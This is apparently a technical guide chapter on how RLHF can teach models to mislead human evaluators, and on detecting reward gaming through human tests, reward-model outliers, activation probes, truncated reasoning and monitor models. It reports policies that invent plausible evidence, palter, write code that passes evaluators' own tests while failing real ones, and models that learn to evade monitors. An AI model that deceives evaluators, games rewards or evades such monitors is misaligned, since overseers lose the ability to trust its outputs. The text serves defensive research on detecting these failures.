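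## Testing whether persuasive answers mislead human evaluators

Wording that sways a judge model may also sway the people who check a policy's answers. A developer can test this by having people evaluate answers whose correctness is known from a better source, such as a full set of tests for a program or experts with unlimited time. Comparing answers from before and after training shows whether approval rose because the answers improved or because wrong answers became more convincing.

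### Approval, error and accuracy

If evaluators mark each answer as correct or incorrect, the developer can calculate:

approval rate = answers approved ÷ all answers

evaluator error rate = (wrong answers approved + correct answers rejected) ÷ all answers

false-positive rate = wrong answers approved ÷ all wrong answers

In this invented case, a policy answers 1,000 questions before and after training and gets half of them right both times.

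| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 400 of 500 | 420 of 500 |
| Wrong answers approved | 200 of 500 | 280 of 500 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 70% |
| Evaluator error rate | 30% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The policy is no more accurate and its evaluators make more mistakes, but a developer who looked only at approval would see a ten-point improvement.

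The error rate helps distinguish evaluators being persuaded by wrong answers from evaluators becoming more lenient. Suppose evaluators had instead approved 450 correct and 250 wrong answers after training. Approval would again be 70%, and the false-positive rate would rise to 50%, but the error rate would stay at 30%. The evaluators would be approving more answers, both correct and wrong, but would still distinguish between them as well as before. In the table, by contrast, the gap between their approval rates for correct and wrong answers shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28.

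When evaluators sometimes misjudge answers, a real gain in accuracy produces a smaller gain in approval. If evaluators approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.4 points of approval. A ten-point gain in approval would then require accuracy to rise by 25 points, for example from 50% to 75%.

The false-positive rate can also be misleading if the wrong answers from before and after training come from different questions. Suppose half of the 500 wrong answers contain obvious errors, which evaluators approve 20% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which they approve 60% of the time. If training corrects all the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the false-positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, although no wrong answer has become more persuasive. A fair comparison uses only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after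 training.

### Experiments with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues made these measurements on two tasks in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already established the correct answers.

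In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter policy wrote Python programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. They trained one on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

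| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluator error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per set-up. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each rise would be about 13 points either way, so the rates clearly rose, but by an uncertain amount.

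Carelessness does not explain the results, since readers used their full three minutes on answers from both versions of the policy, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

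The evaluators' comments help explain what persuaded them. The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training, but before training that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the policy invented plausible statistics and quotations, or picked real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. It also argued more consistently. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the error.

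Wrong programs from the trained policy often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the earlier version typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained policy's program fooled the evaluator and the earlier program didn't, even though the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own few tests.

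The researchers then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier work had developed the method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on that model. AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one (guessing gives 50%). On the policy trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing, even after the researchers modified it and searched for better settings. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned to switch between two kinds of behaviour, whereas the RLHF policy may have written its good and bad programs in much the same way.

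### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, which would make any misleading behaviour unintended. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which also appeared on the ICLR 2026 blog. They describe problems they found in the original code while trying to build on the study.

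In the reading task, the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before passing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

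An odd pattern in the answers prompted the investigation. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The original team's released model from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time. Counting the letters would have shown that something was wrong.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) This time, the proxy reward and accuracy rose together.

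It is less clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompting but again cut the story short for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the full story was essential to the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so they said that reward gaming was already absent. That claim conflicts with their summary, which attributes the original gaming entirely to the missing information. The claim also depends on a narrow definition of gaming, because a proxy reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance still rises without a matching gain in quality.

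In their replication, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three original set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. They found that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not retrain the programming policy.

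The original team replied that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source. This is a reasonable account of hurried supervision, but the evaluators in their study had the passage. It also doesn't explain why the policy saw so little of the story, since a lack of time to check answers would limit only the evaluator.

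The evaluators' mistakes are still real. They saw the full passages, the correct answers came from an independent source, and they approved wrong answers from the trained policy more often. However, it is unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a policy. The reading results are therefore good evidence that arguments selected for plausibility during training can mislead people, but weak evidence of how often RLHF has this effect. The criticism applies less to the programming results, but those are less certain because they come from only ten evaluators.

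### Measuring misleading rhetoric

Approval and error rates show that evaluators were misled, but not what misled them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They measure four forms of it:

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent language with no substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
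- **Paltering** means using true statements to mislead, for example by describing a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

They also propose a number, the Bullshit Index, for how little a model's claims depend on its own estimate of the truth. For each statement, the researchers ask the model separately whether the statement is true and record the probability it gives to "yes". They then check whether its answer to the user asserted the statement, and calculate

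index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average probability for statements the model asserted, and μ₀ is the average for those it denied. The standard deviation of all the probabilities is σ, and q is the share of statements the model asserted. The result r is the correlation between the model's estimates and its claims. Suppose a shop's assistant model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for whether a product has each of four features.

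| Features it tells the customer are present | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined |

A model that reverses the truth every time gets the same low index as an honest one, so the sign of r matters. The index is undefined for a model that says yes to everything, because there are no denials to compare. This gap is serious because rewarding a model for pleasing customers pushes it toward this behavior. Evaluators should therefore report a count of false claims alongside the index.

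Liang and colleagues made such a count in a simulated shop. A customer asked for a particular feature, and the assistant had private information that listed the feature as present or absent in the cheapest product, or had no entry for it. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature. The index rose by 0.285. When the researchers asked the model separately what was true, its estimates had not worsened as much, so the change was mainly in what it told customers.

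All four forms of rhetoric became more common, but they were not equally harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form reduced the value people got from their purchasing decisions. After RLHF, paltering was the most harmful, and its estimated harm had grown from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect before or after training. A developer who only counted suspicious phrases would give empty rhetoric the same weight as omissions that led people to buy the wrong product.

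People often disagree about whether an answer contains these forms. Liang and colleagues had 1,200 participants label answers to 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and form. Agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model used for the main counts matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time, and always did so when at least 80% of people agreed.

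In a second study, participants saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before responding, and 89% to 96% of their responses agreed with the verdict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably influenced the participants. This agreement is weak evidence that the judge was right, because the participants had just read a persuasive explanation, much like the evaluators the study was meant to protect.

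Liang and colleagues report index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a separate set of scenarios, which would mean that these models' claims hardly depended on their estimates. But the correlations printed beside those values are −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 under the paper's formula. A misplaced decimal point in the correlations would explain the mismatch. The high values could also be misleading because the test used only scenarios with a known drawback. If a model rated nearly every drawback as real, its estimates would have varied little, which can produce a weak correlation, and so a high index, even in a fairly honest model.

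### Paid annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, but that feedback from paid annotators differs in important ways. The 2025 GPT‑4o update, for example, included a reward based on users' ratings of their own conversations.

An annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question. The developer can train the annotator, supply instructions and sources, and check the verdicts against known answers. A user has a personal stake in the conversation and may enjoy agreement or reassurance for its own sake. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may not be typical. But users eventually learn things that an annotator never will, such as whether the advice worked.

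The developer can use the error rates above to test whether answers mislead annotators, but testing whether they mislead users often requires judging correctness from a later outcome. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. After RLHF, the model recommends a cheaper one whose filter type is not specified. The customer may rate the conversation highly and discover the problem only when the vacuum arrives.

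Suppose that after an update to a shop's model, the share of rated conversations that get a thumbs-up rises from 60% to 70%, but the share of purchases that customers return also rises, from 8% to 12%. The new model may be more misleading, but before concluding that, the developer should check that the mix of products and customers hasn't changed and include unrated conversations in the comparison.

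### How strongly current models can persuade

The policies in the reading and programming experiments were small models from 2023. A study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first released in June 2026, gives a better idea of what current models can do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on British policy questions in written conversations. Elite competitive debaters moved participants' views 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

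In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' message length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

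The study shows that a developer can't assume an evaluator will sense when a fluent answer is false. It does not show that reward gaming produces the effects it found, because these systems had instructions to persuade and the participants were giving opinions rather than checking answers.

### Designing the human test

A developer should first check what information the policy, the reward model and the evaluators each receive. If an expert can't answer the question using only the text the policy sees, training can't teach the policy to answer it reliably. Evaluators who lack the source can judge only how plausible an answer sounds. To measure how this affects their accuracy, the developer can give the source to half of them and compare the two groups' error rates, since any difference comes from being able to check the answer.

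The test should also vary the time limit. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator with three minutes can read only about a fifth of it. Suppose training raises the false-positive rate from 40% to 56% when evaluators have three minutes, but only from 20% to 22% when they have thirty. The trained policy's answers then mainly mislead evaluators who are short of time, and a longer check on a sample would catch most of the errors. If the rate with thirty minutes instead rose from 20% to 36%, extra time would lower the false-positive rate but would not reduce the increase caused by training.

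Evaluators' expertise affects how far the results apply. Wen and colleagues gave their recruits practice tasks and kept 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers, removing those who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model too readily. Such evaluators are probably more careful than most people who rate chatbots. The study did not compare evaluators of different ability, but a developer can do so by including a group of specialists.

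The developer should also report how often evaluators agree. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most omitted this from their methods. Low agreement may mean that the question is unclear or the task is too hard. As with judge models, high agreement does not prove accuracy.

Evaluators should not know which version of the policy wrote an answer. They should see answers from the two versions in random order, and no one should judge the same question twice, since the first attempt would make the second easier. Both versions' sets of answers should have the same share of correct answers, or the developer should reweight the results, because evaluators who come to expect correct answers may approve more answers, whether or not they are correct. Paying evaluators for correct verdicts rather than speed gives them a reason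 to check the answers.

Even a carefully blinded comparison cannot show whether the trained policy's answers are more convincing because they are more fluent or because they contain invented evidence. A neutral paraphrase can help separate these causes. As in the swap test for judge models, a language model rewrites the answers from both versions in the same plain style without changing their claims. One group of evaluators then judges the originals, and another judges the paraphrases. The figures below are invented.

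| | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, original wording | 40% | 56% | 16 points |
| Wrong answers approved, neutral paraphrase | 40% | 46% | 6 points |

Paraphrasing the answers to remove their style eliminates 10 of the 16 points of extra approval, so most of it came from wording. The other six came from something the paraphrase kept, such as a fabricated statistic or a misleading choice of facts. The developer also needs to paraphrase the correct answers. If their approval falls just as much, the paraphrasing may have made every answer less clear.

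This control takes more evaluations than a simple comparison. Reliably distinguishing 56% from 46% requires about 390 wrong answers per version. Adding an equal number of correct answers brings the total across all four versions to 3,120 verdicts, or 156 hours at three minutes each. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours. A developer with a smaller budget could paraphrase only the trained policy's answers, but could not then tell whether the rewriting itself had changed the approval rate.

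## Looking for signs inside the policy and the reward model

People and judge models assess an answer by its text, but two answers that read equally well can come from different computations. Suppose a maths problem has the ID number 48, which is also the correct answer. One model works the problem out, while another copies the ID and writes plausible working to match. A reader who doesn't notice the ID can't tell the two apart. Reward model scores are similarly ambiguous, since a score of 0.9 can reflect a correct answer or one that only sounds correct.

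Developers can look for such differences in activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model calculates for each token. This requires access to the model's layers, which customers of a commercial service don't have. Computing the self-internalization gap requires only the policy's token probabilities.

Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward gaming that the reward is least reliable on unfamiliar text, so many of these methods look for activations that differ from those the starting model's answers produce.

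### Outliers in the reward model

A standard reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its final activations into a score. Those activations describe the whole answer, including much that has nothing to do with whether people prefer it. *InfoRM* (2024) proposed squeezing them through a bottleneck, a compact list of numbers from which a small network calculates the reward. Training aims to maximize

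I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S is the bottleneck's description of it and Y records which answer people preferred. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The first term favours keeping whatever predicts the preference. The second penalizes keeping anything else, and β sets how heavily.

The paper's Cluster Separation Index tracks how the policy moves in this compressed space. The developer sorts the policy's answers into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. The index is based on these distances, so it rises sharply when a group of answers appears far from any of the starting model's answers.

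Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, an extended version of the same work, test each answer separately. For an answer with bottleneck description s, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here μ is the average description of the starting model's answers, and Σ, their covariance, measures how those descriptions vary. A difference from the average counts for more in a direction where the starting model's answers varied little. Suppose the bottleneck has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 2 away from the average on the first number alone has a distance of 2, while one 0.5 away on the second alone has a distance of 5. If the descriptions follow a bell curve, about 14% of the starting model's answers lie at least as far out as the first answer,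 but about 4 in a million lie as far out as the second. The researchers count an answer as an outlier when this figure is below 1%, and track the share of outliers during training.

The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. The late answers that GPT-4 labelled as gamed lay much further out than the policy's other answers. Neither straight-line distance nor the activations of a standard reward model separated the two groups, and many outliers in the standard model's activations were not gamed. A developer can still train against a standard reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor.

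The researchers told GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, replies that missed the question, and verbose or repetitive text. These faults are fairly visible, so the results don't show whether a fluent answer with an invented source would be an outlier. The test may also flag more than 1% of ordinary answers, despite its 1% threshold. The researchers first discard the starting model's most distant answers so that the rest fit a bell curve better, which makes the model's answers look less varied than they are. A developer can measure the actual rate on fresh answers from the starting model.

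A policy can also drift without producing outliers. In the customer-service example, some early answers already ended with a list of "key takeaways", so no single answer looks unusual as the lists spread, and every cluster is still close to one of the starting model's answers. Comparing the average description at each checkpoint with μ would be more likely to reveal this change.

### An auditor trained against a hacker

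*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on generated examples of gaming, which an outlier test doesn't need. The examples come from a "Hacker", a copy of the starting model that learns to score highly on a fixed reward model while evading detection. The classifier, called the "Auditor", is a small network that uses the activations in the reward model's second-to-last layer to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine.

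The genuine examples are answers that people preferred, which the researchers also checked against task-specific measures of quality. Choosing the gamed examples is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. The researchers therefore calculate

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards. C is 1 when, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. G is then 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5. If C is 0.9, the suspicion is 0.05, but if C is 0.2, it is 0.4. The formula picks out answers that score highly for unusual reasons, so it could also pick out answers that are good in unusual ways.

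To test the Auditor, the researchers took 500 genuine and 500 gamed answers, all with rewards above 0.85.

| Method | Average for genuine answers | Average for gamed answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, from the text alone | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward model's activations therefore contained information about gaming that its score lacked. But GPT-4 also detected gaming fairly well from the text, so many of the gamed answers must have had visible flaws.

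The Auditor's accuracy in other settings is unclear. Its error rates were between 4.4% and 8.6% in tests on flattery, length and code, but its average AUROC in another comparison was 0.82. Error rates that low would require an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the two results must come from different sets of answers. Accuracy also depends on the kind of gaming. An Auditor trained on flattery worked moderately well on length, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gave AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

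The same measurements show gaming spreading through a policy's answers during training. The share of answers with high rewards and low values of C grew to 26% for flattery, 40% for length and 42% for code. Because only some answers changed in this way, an average over all of them would understate the change.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures that originate in the preference data. This is a serious gap for persuasive wording, because if raters often preferred confident wrong answers, confidence becomes part of the direction that C treats as genuine. Checking the preferred answers for correctness helps, but only on tasks where the developer can tell which answers are correct.

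### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

Other methods read the policy instead of the reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure how much the policy's last layer shrinks the total size of its activations:

energy loss = sum of |input activations| − sum of |output activations|

"Energy" here means the sum of the numbers' absolute values, ignoring their signs. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over every token in the answer. If a layer receives 3, −2 and 1 for one token and produces 1, −1 and 2, its energy loss for that token is 6 − 4 = 2.

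Energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning in every model tested, including Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a rise alone is not a warning sign. Energy loss was highest in answers that GPT-4 labelled as gamed. The researchers associate gaming with an "excessive" increase, but their definition gives no threshold, so a developer would have to set one for each model.

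They also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much an answer can depend on its prompt. This may explain why gamed answers are often generic. However, a lower limit does not mean that the answers have become less relevant, because their dependence on the prompt may already have been below the new limit.

An experiment that changes energy loss directly gives better evidence. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a policy's energy loss differed from the starting model's. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the penalized Llama 3 policy in 76% of comparisons and an ordinarily trained one in 7%. Most of the gamed answers with very high energy loss also disappeared. The penalty may work partly by keeping the policy near its starting point, as a KL penalty does, although the policy trained with it also beat a KL-penalized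 policy by 59% to 11%.

### Monitoring activations as the model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, look for reward gaming while the model is still generating an answer. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward gaming. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at each of the last four layers into features. A simple classifier then estimates, for each token, the probability that the activations came from the gaming version. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

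The researchers then tested the monitor on versions they had not used to build it, fine-tuned with between 5% and 90% gaming examples. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the truth and reported F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of gamed answers that the monitor flags, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. On direct answers from these versions, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95.

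In Llama, the signal was strongest near the start of the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. Stopping an answer early would therefore work better for Llama than for Qwen. Averaging the probabilities across an answer can hide a short passage of reward gaming. If 20 tokens of a 200-token answer have a reward-gaming probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.2, the average is 0.27, and the monitor passes the answer.

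The study can't establish that activations reveal gaming when the text looks normal, although the researchers say they often do. GPT-4o judged only the text, so if the monitor correctly flagged an answer that looked normal, the comparison probably counted the flag as a false alarm. The classifiers also learned to tell two versions of the model apart, and the versions' training data differed in more than gaming. A monitor built from deliberate examples may fail on gaming that arises by accident, just as the probe that detected a sleeper agent failed on Wen and colleagues' RLHF policy.

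### Cutting the reasoning short

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. A policy that gets its answer from a loophole doesn't need most of that reasoning, however convincing it looks. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect gaming. The method cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and calculates the average reward at each point. The area under the curve of these averages is the TRACE score. The method doesn't use the model's activations, but the developer must be able to edit the model's reasoning and score answers with the training reward.

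In this invented example, both policies earn the full reward when they finish their reasoning.

| Share of reasoning kept | Reward, policy using a leaked answer | Reward, policy solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The researchers planted loopholes in maths and programming tasks. In some runs they disguised the correct answer to a maths problem as the problem's ID number, and in others the checker accepted any negative number. They could then identify gaming without a judge, by supplying a wrong ID or rechecking the answer with the loophole closed. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on maths, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On code, where the prompt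 contained a solution, TRACE reached 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

The team also trained a model on the same maths task without the loophole, so that it could raise its reward only by solving problems. Its TRACE score stayed flat, while the gaming model's rose sharply. KL divergence and reasoning length changed similarly in both models, so neither measure would have distinguished them.

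In practice a developer has no clean model to compare against, so the researchers flag answers that score above the starting policy's average. A policy that learned to solve familiar problems with little reasoning could also score above that average, though using difficult problems reduces this risk. The method also fails if the policy stops reasoning, as one small model did when the checker accepted any program containing the word "else".

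TRACE suits tasks with checkable answers because the reward usually depends on one result, and the developer can see when the policy has that result. Essay writing has no such point. A capable model might score 7.5 out of 10 for an essay written after a tenth of its planning and 8 after all of it, whether the score comes from good arguments or a pleasing layout. Persuasive wording also may not save effort, since a policy that invents a detailed justification for a wrong answer could need as much reasoning as one that finds the right answer.

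### Lie detectors and truthful templates

If persuasive answers often contain falsehoods, a developer could look for signs that the model represents its own statements as false. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the July 2026 study in which a small model learned to begin answers with "Unfortunately", tested this on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The detector is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations. The researchers trained it on labelled truthful and deceptive answers, using activations from the original model's middle layer at the last token of each answer.

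To label the preference data, an expensive labeller reviewed the answers that the probe flagged, and a cheap, easily fooled one reviewed the rest. Both labellers were simulated. The cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the expensive one preferred a detected lie about 12% of the time. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of undetected deceptive answers after training was 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% for the largest.

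The probe's false-positive rate, the share of truthful answers it wrongly flags, depended heavily on its training data. When that data matched the task and the probe caught 90% of lies, the rate was below 3% for models larger than 1 billion parameters. For Qwen models, a probe trained on a different dataset had a rate above 30%. At the strictest settings, a probe trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers. As a policy's style drifts, its answers may also come to differ from the probe's training text, so developers should recheck the false-positive rate on answers from later checkpoints.

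Even a perfect lie detector would miss some gaming, because a gamed answer can be true. Many of the answers that followed the "Unfortunately" template were truthful, and the researchers concluded that the template probably earned high rewards regardless of content. A deception probe that passes these answers is working correctly, because it doesn't test whether an answer deserved its score. An answer can also be false without being deceptive. A policy that confidently gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened may have no internal sign that the year is wrong.

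The researchers kept the probe out of the reinforcement learning reward because earlier studies found that models can learn to evade a monitor they are trained against. Penalizing outliers or energy loss carries a similar risk, so a developer who wants to penalize one signal should keep another out of training.

### What happens when the policy improves

An outlier shows that an answer is unlike the policy's earlier ones, which can happen because the policy has improved as well as because it is gaming the reward. Suppose 10% of a policy's new answers are gamed and the rest are real improvements. If 60% of the gamed answers and 10% of the improved ones are outliers, then 15% of all the new answers are outliers, with 6% gamed and 9% improved. Most of the outliers are improvements, even though a gamed answer is six times as likely to be an outlier.

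A good test of any internal signal of reward gaming includes a policy that has improved without gaming. Most of the studies compare gamed answers with something other than answers from such a policy.

| Signal | Where it comes from | Evidence from a policy that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | Reward model's bottleneck | Indirect: better-rated policies had few outliers |
| Auditor | Reward model's second-to-last layer | Indirect: policies trained with it passed more new tests |
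| Energy loss | Policy's last layer | Indirect: penalized policies won more comparisons |
| Activation monitor | Policy's last four layers | None: the comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning |
| TRACE | Rewards after partial reasoning | Direct: the score stayed flat without a loophole |
| Lie detector | Original model's middle layer | None: the labels recorded deception, not quality |

The indirect evidence varies in strength. Policies that Miao and colleagues trained against InfoRM improved on the starting model while producing few outliers, which shows that a policy can improve while most of its answers stay close to the starting model's. But GPT-4 judged the improvement, and InfoRM supplied both the reward and the space in which the researchers counted outliers. When they also penalized distance from the starting model's answers, the penalty helped keep the count low. The energy-loss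 results have the same weakness, since the penalty itself held the signal down.

The Auditor's genuine examples came from the preference dataset and its gamed ones from the Hacker, so the Auditor could have learned to recognize who wrote an answer. The researchers ruled out one simpler shortcut by testing it on genuine answers with low values of C and gamed answers with high ones, where its average AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. Using the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspect answers during training provides better evidence. A Llama model trained this way solved 38.4% of programming problems on tests it had not trained on, compared with 31.6% before reinforcement learning and 37.1% after ordinary training. The model would probably have improved much less if the Auditor had treated every unfamiliar answer as gamed.

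Before relying on any of these signals, a developer can test them by training two copies of the starting model on tasks with reliable answers, one with a sound reward and one with a reward that has a known flaw, and comparing checkpoints with similar KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose outliers rise from 1% to 14% under the flawed reward. If they rise to 12% under the sound reward, the signal mostly measures how far the policy has moved. If they rise only to 2%, the signal distinguishes gaming from improvement, at least for that flaw.

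Open-ended writing has no fully reliable reward for training the control. Instead, a developer can have experts correct and improve a few hundred of the starting model's answers, and reword a similar number without improving them. If the method flags the improved answers more often than the reworded ones, it is responding to quality as well as unfamiliar style, so it will also flag a policy that improves.

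## Using a model to find gaming in transcripts, and checking that it works

A monitor is a language model that reads outputs or transcripts and flags likely reward gaming. It needs only text, whereas reading a policy's activations requires access to the policy's layers. Unlike a judge, which estimates how good an answer is, a monitor estimates whether the policy got its score without doing the task. Wording that sways a judge may also sway a monitor, so a developer has to measure the monitor's errors before relying on its flags.

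### Prompting and scoring a monitor

The developer gives the monitor a description of reward gaming and some examples, and asks it for brief reasoning followed by a probability from 0 to 100. The developer then chooses a threshold, often 50, and flags any output that scores at or above it.

Suppose a monitor gives probabilities of gaming of 60%, 50% and 30% to three gamed outputs, and 40%, 10% and 5% to three clean ones. If it flags outputs at 50% or above, it catches two of the three gamed outputs, a detection rate of 67%. It flags none of the clean ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean outputs that it wrongly flags, is zero.

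The monitor assigns the gamed output a higher probability in eight of the nine pairs of a gamed and a clean output, so its AUROC, the measure used earlier for probes, is 0.89.

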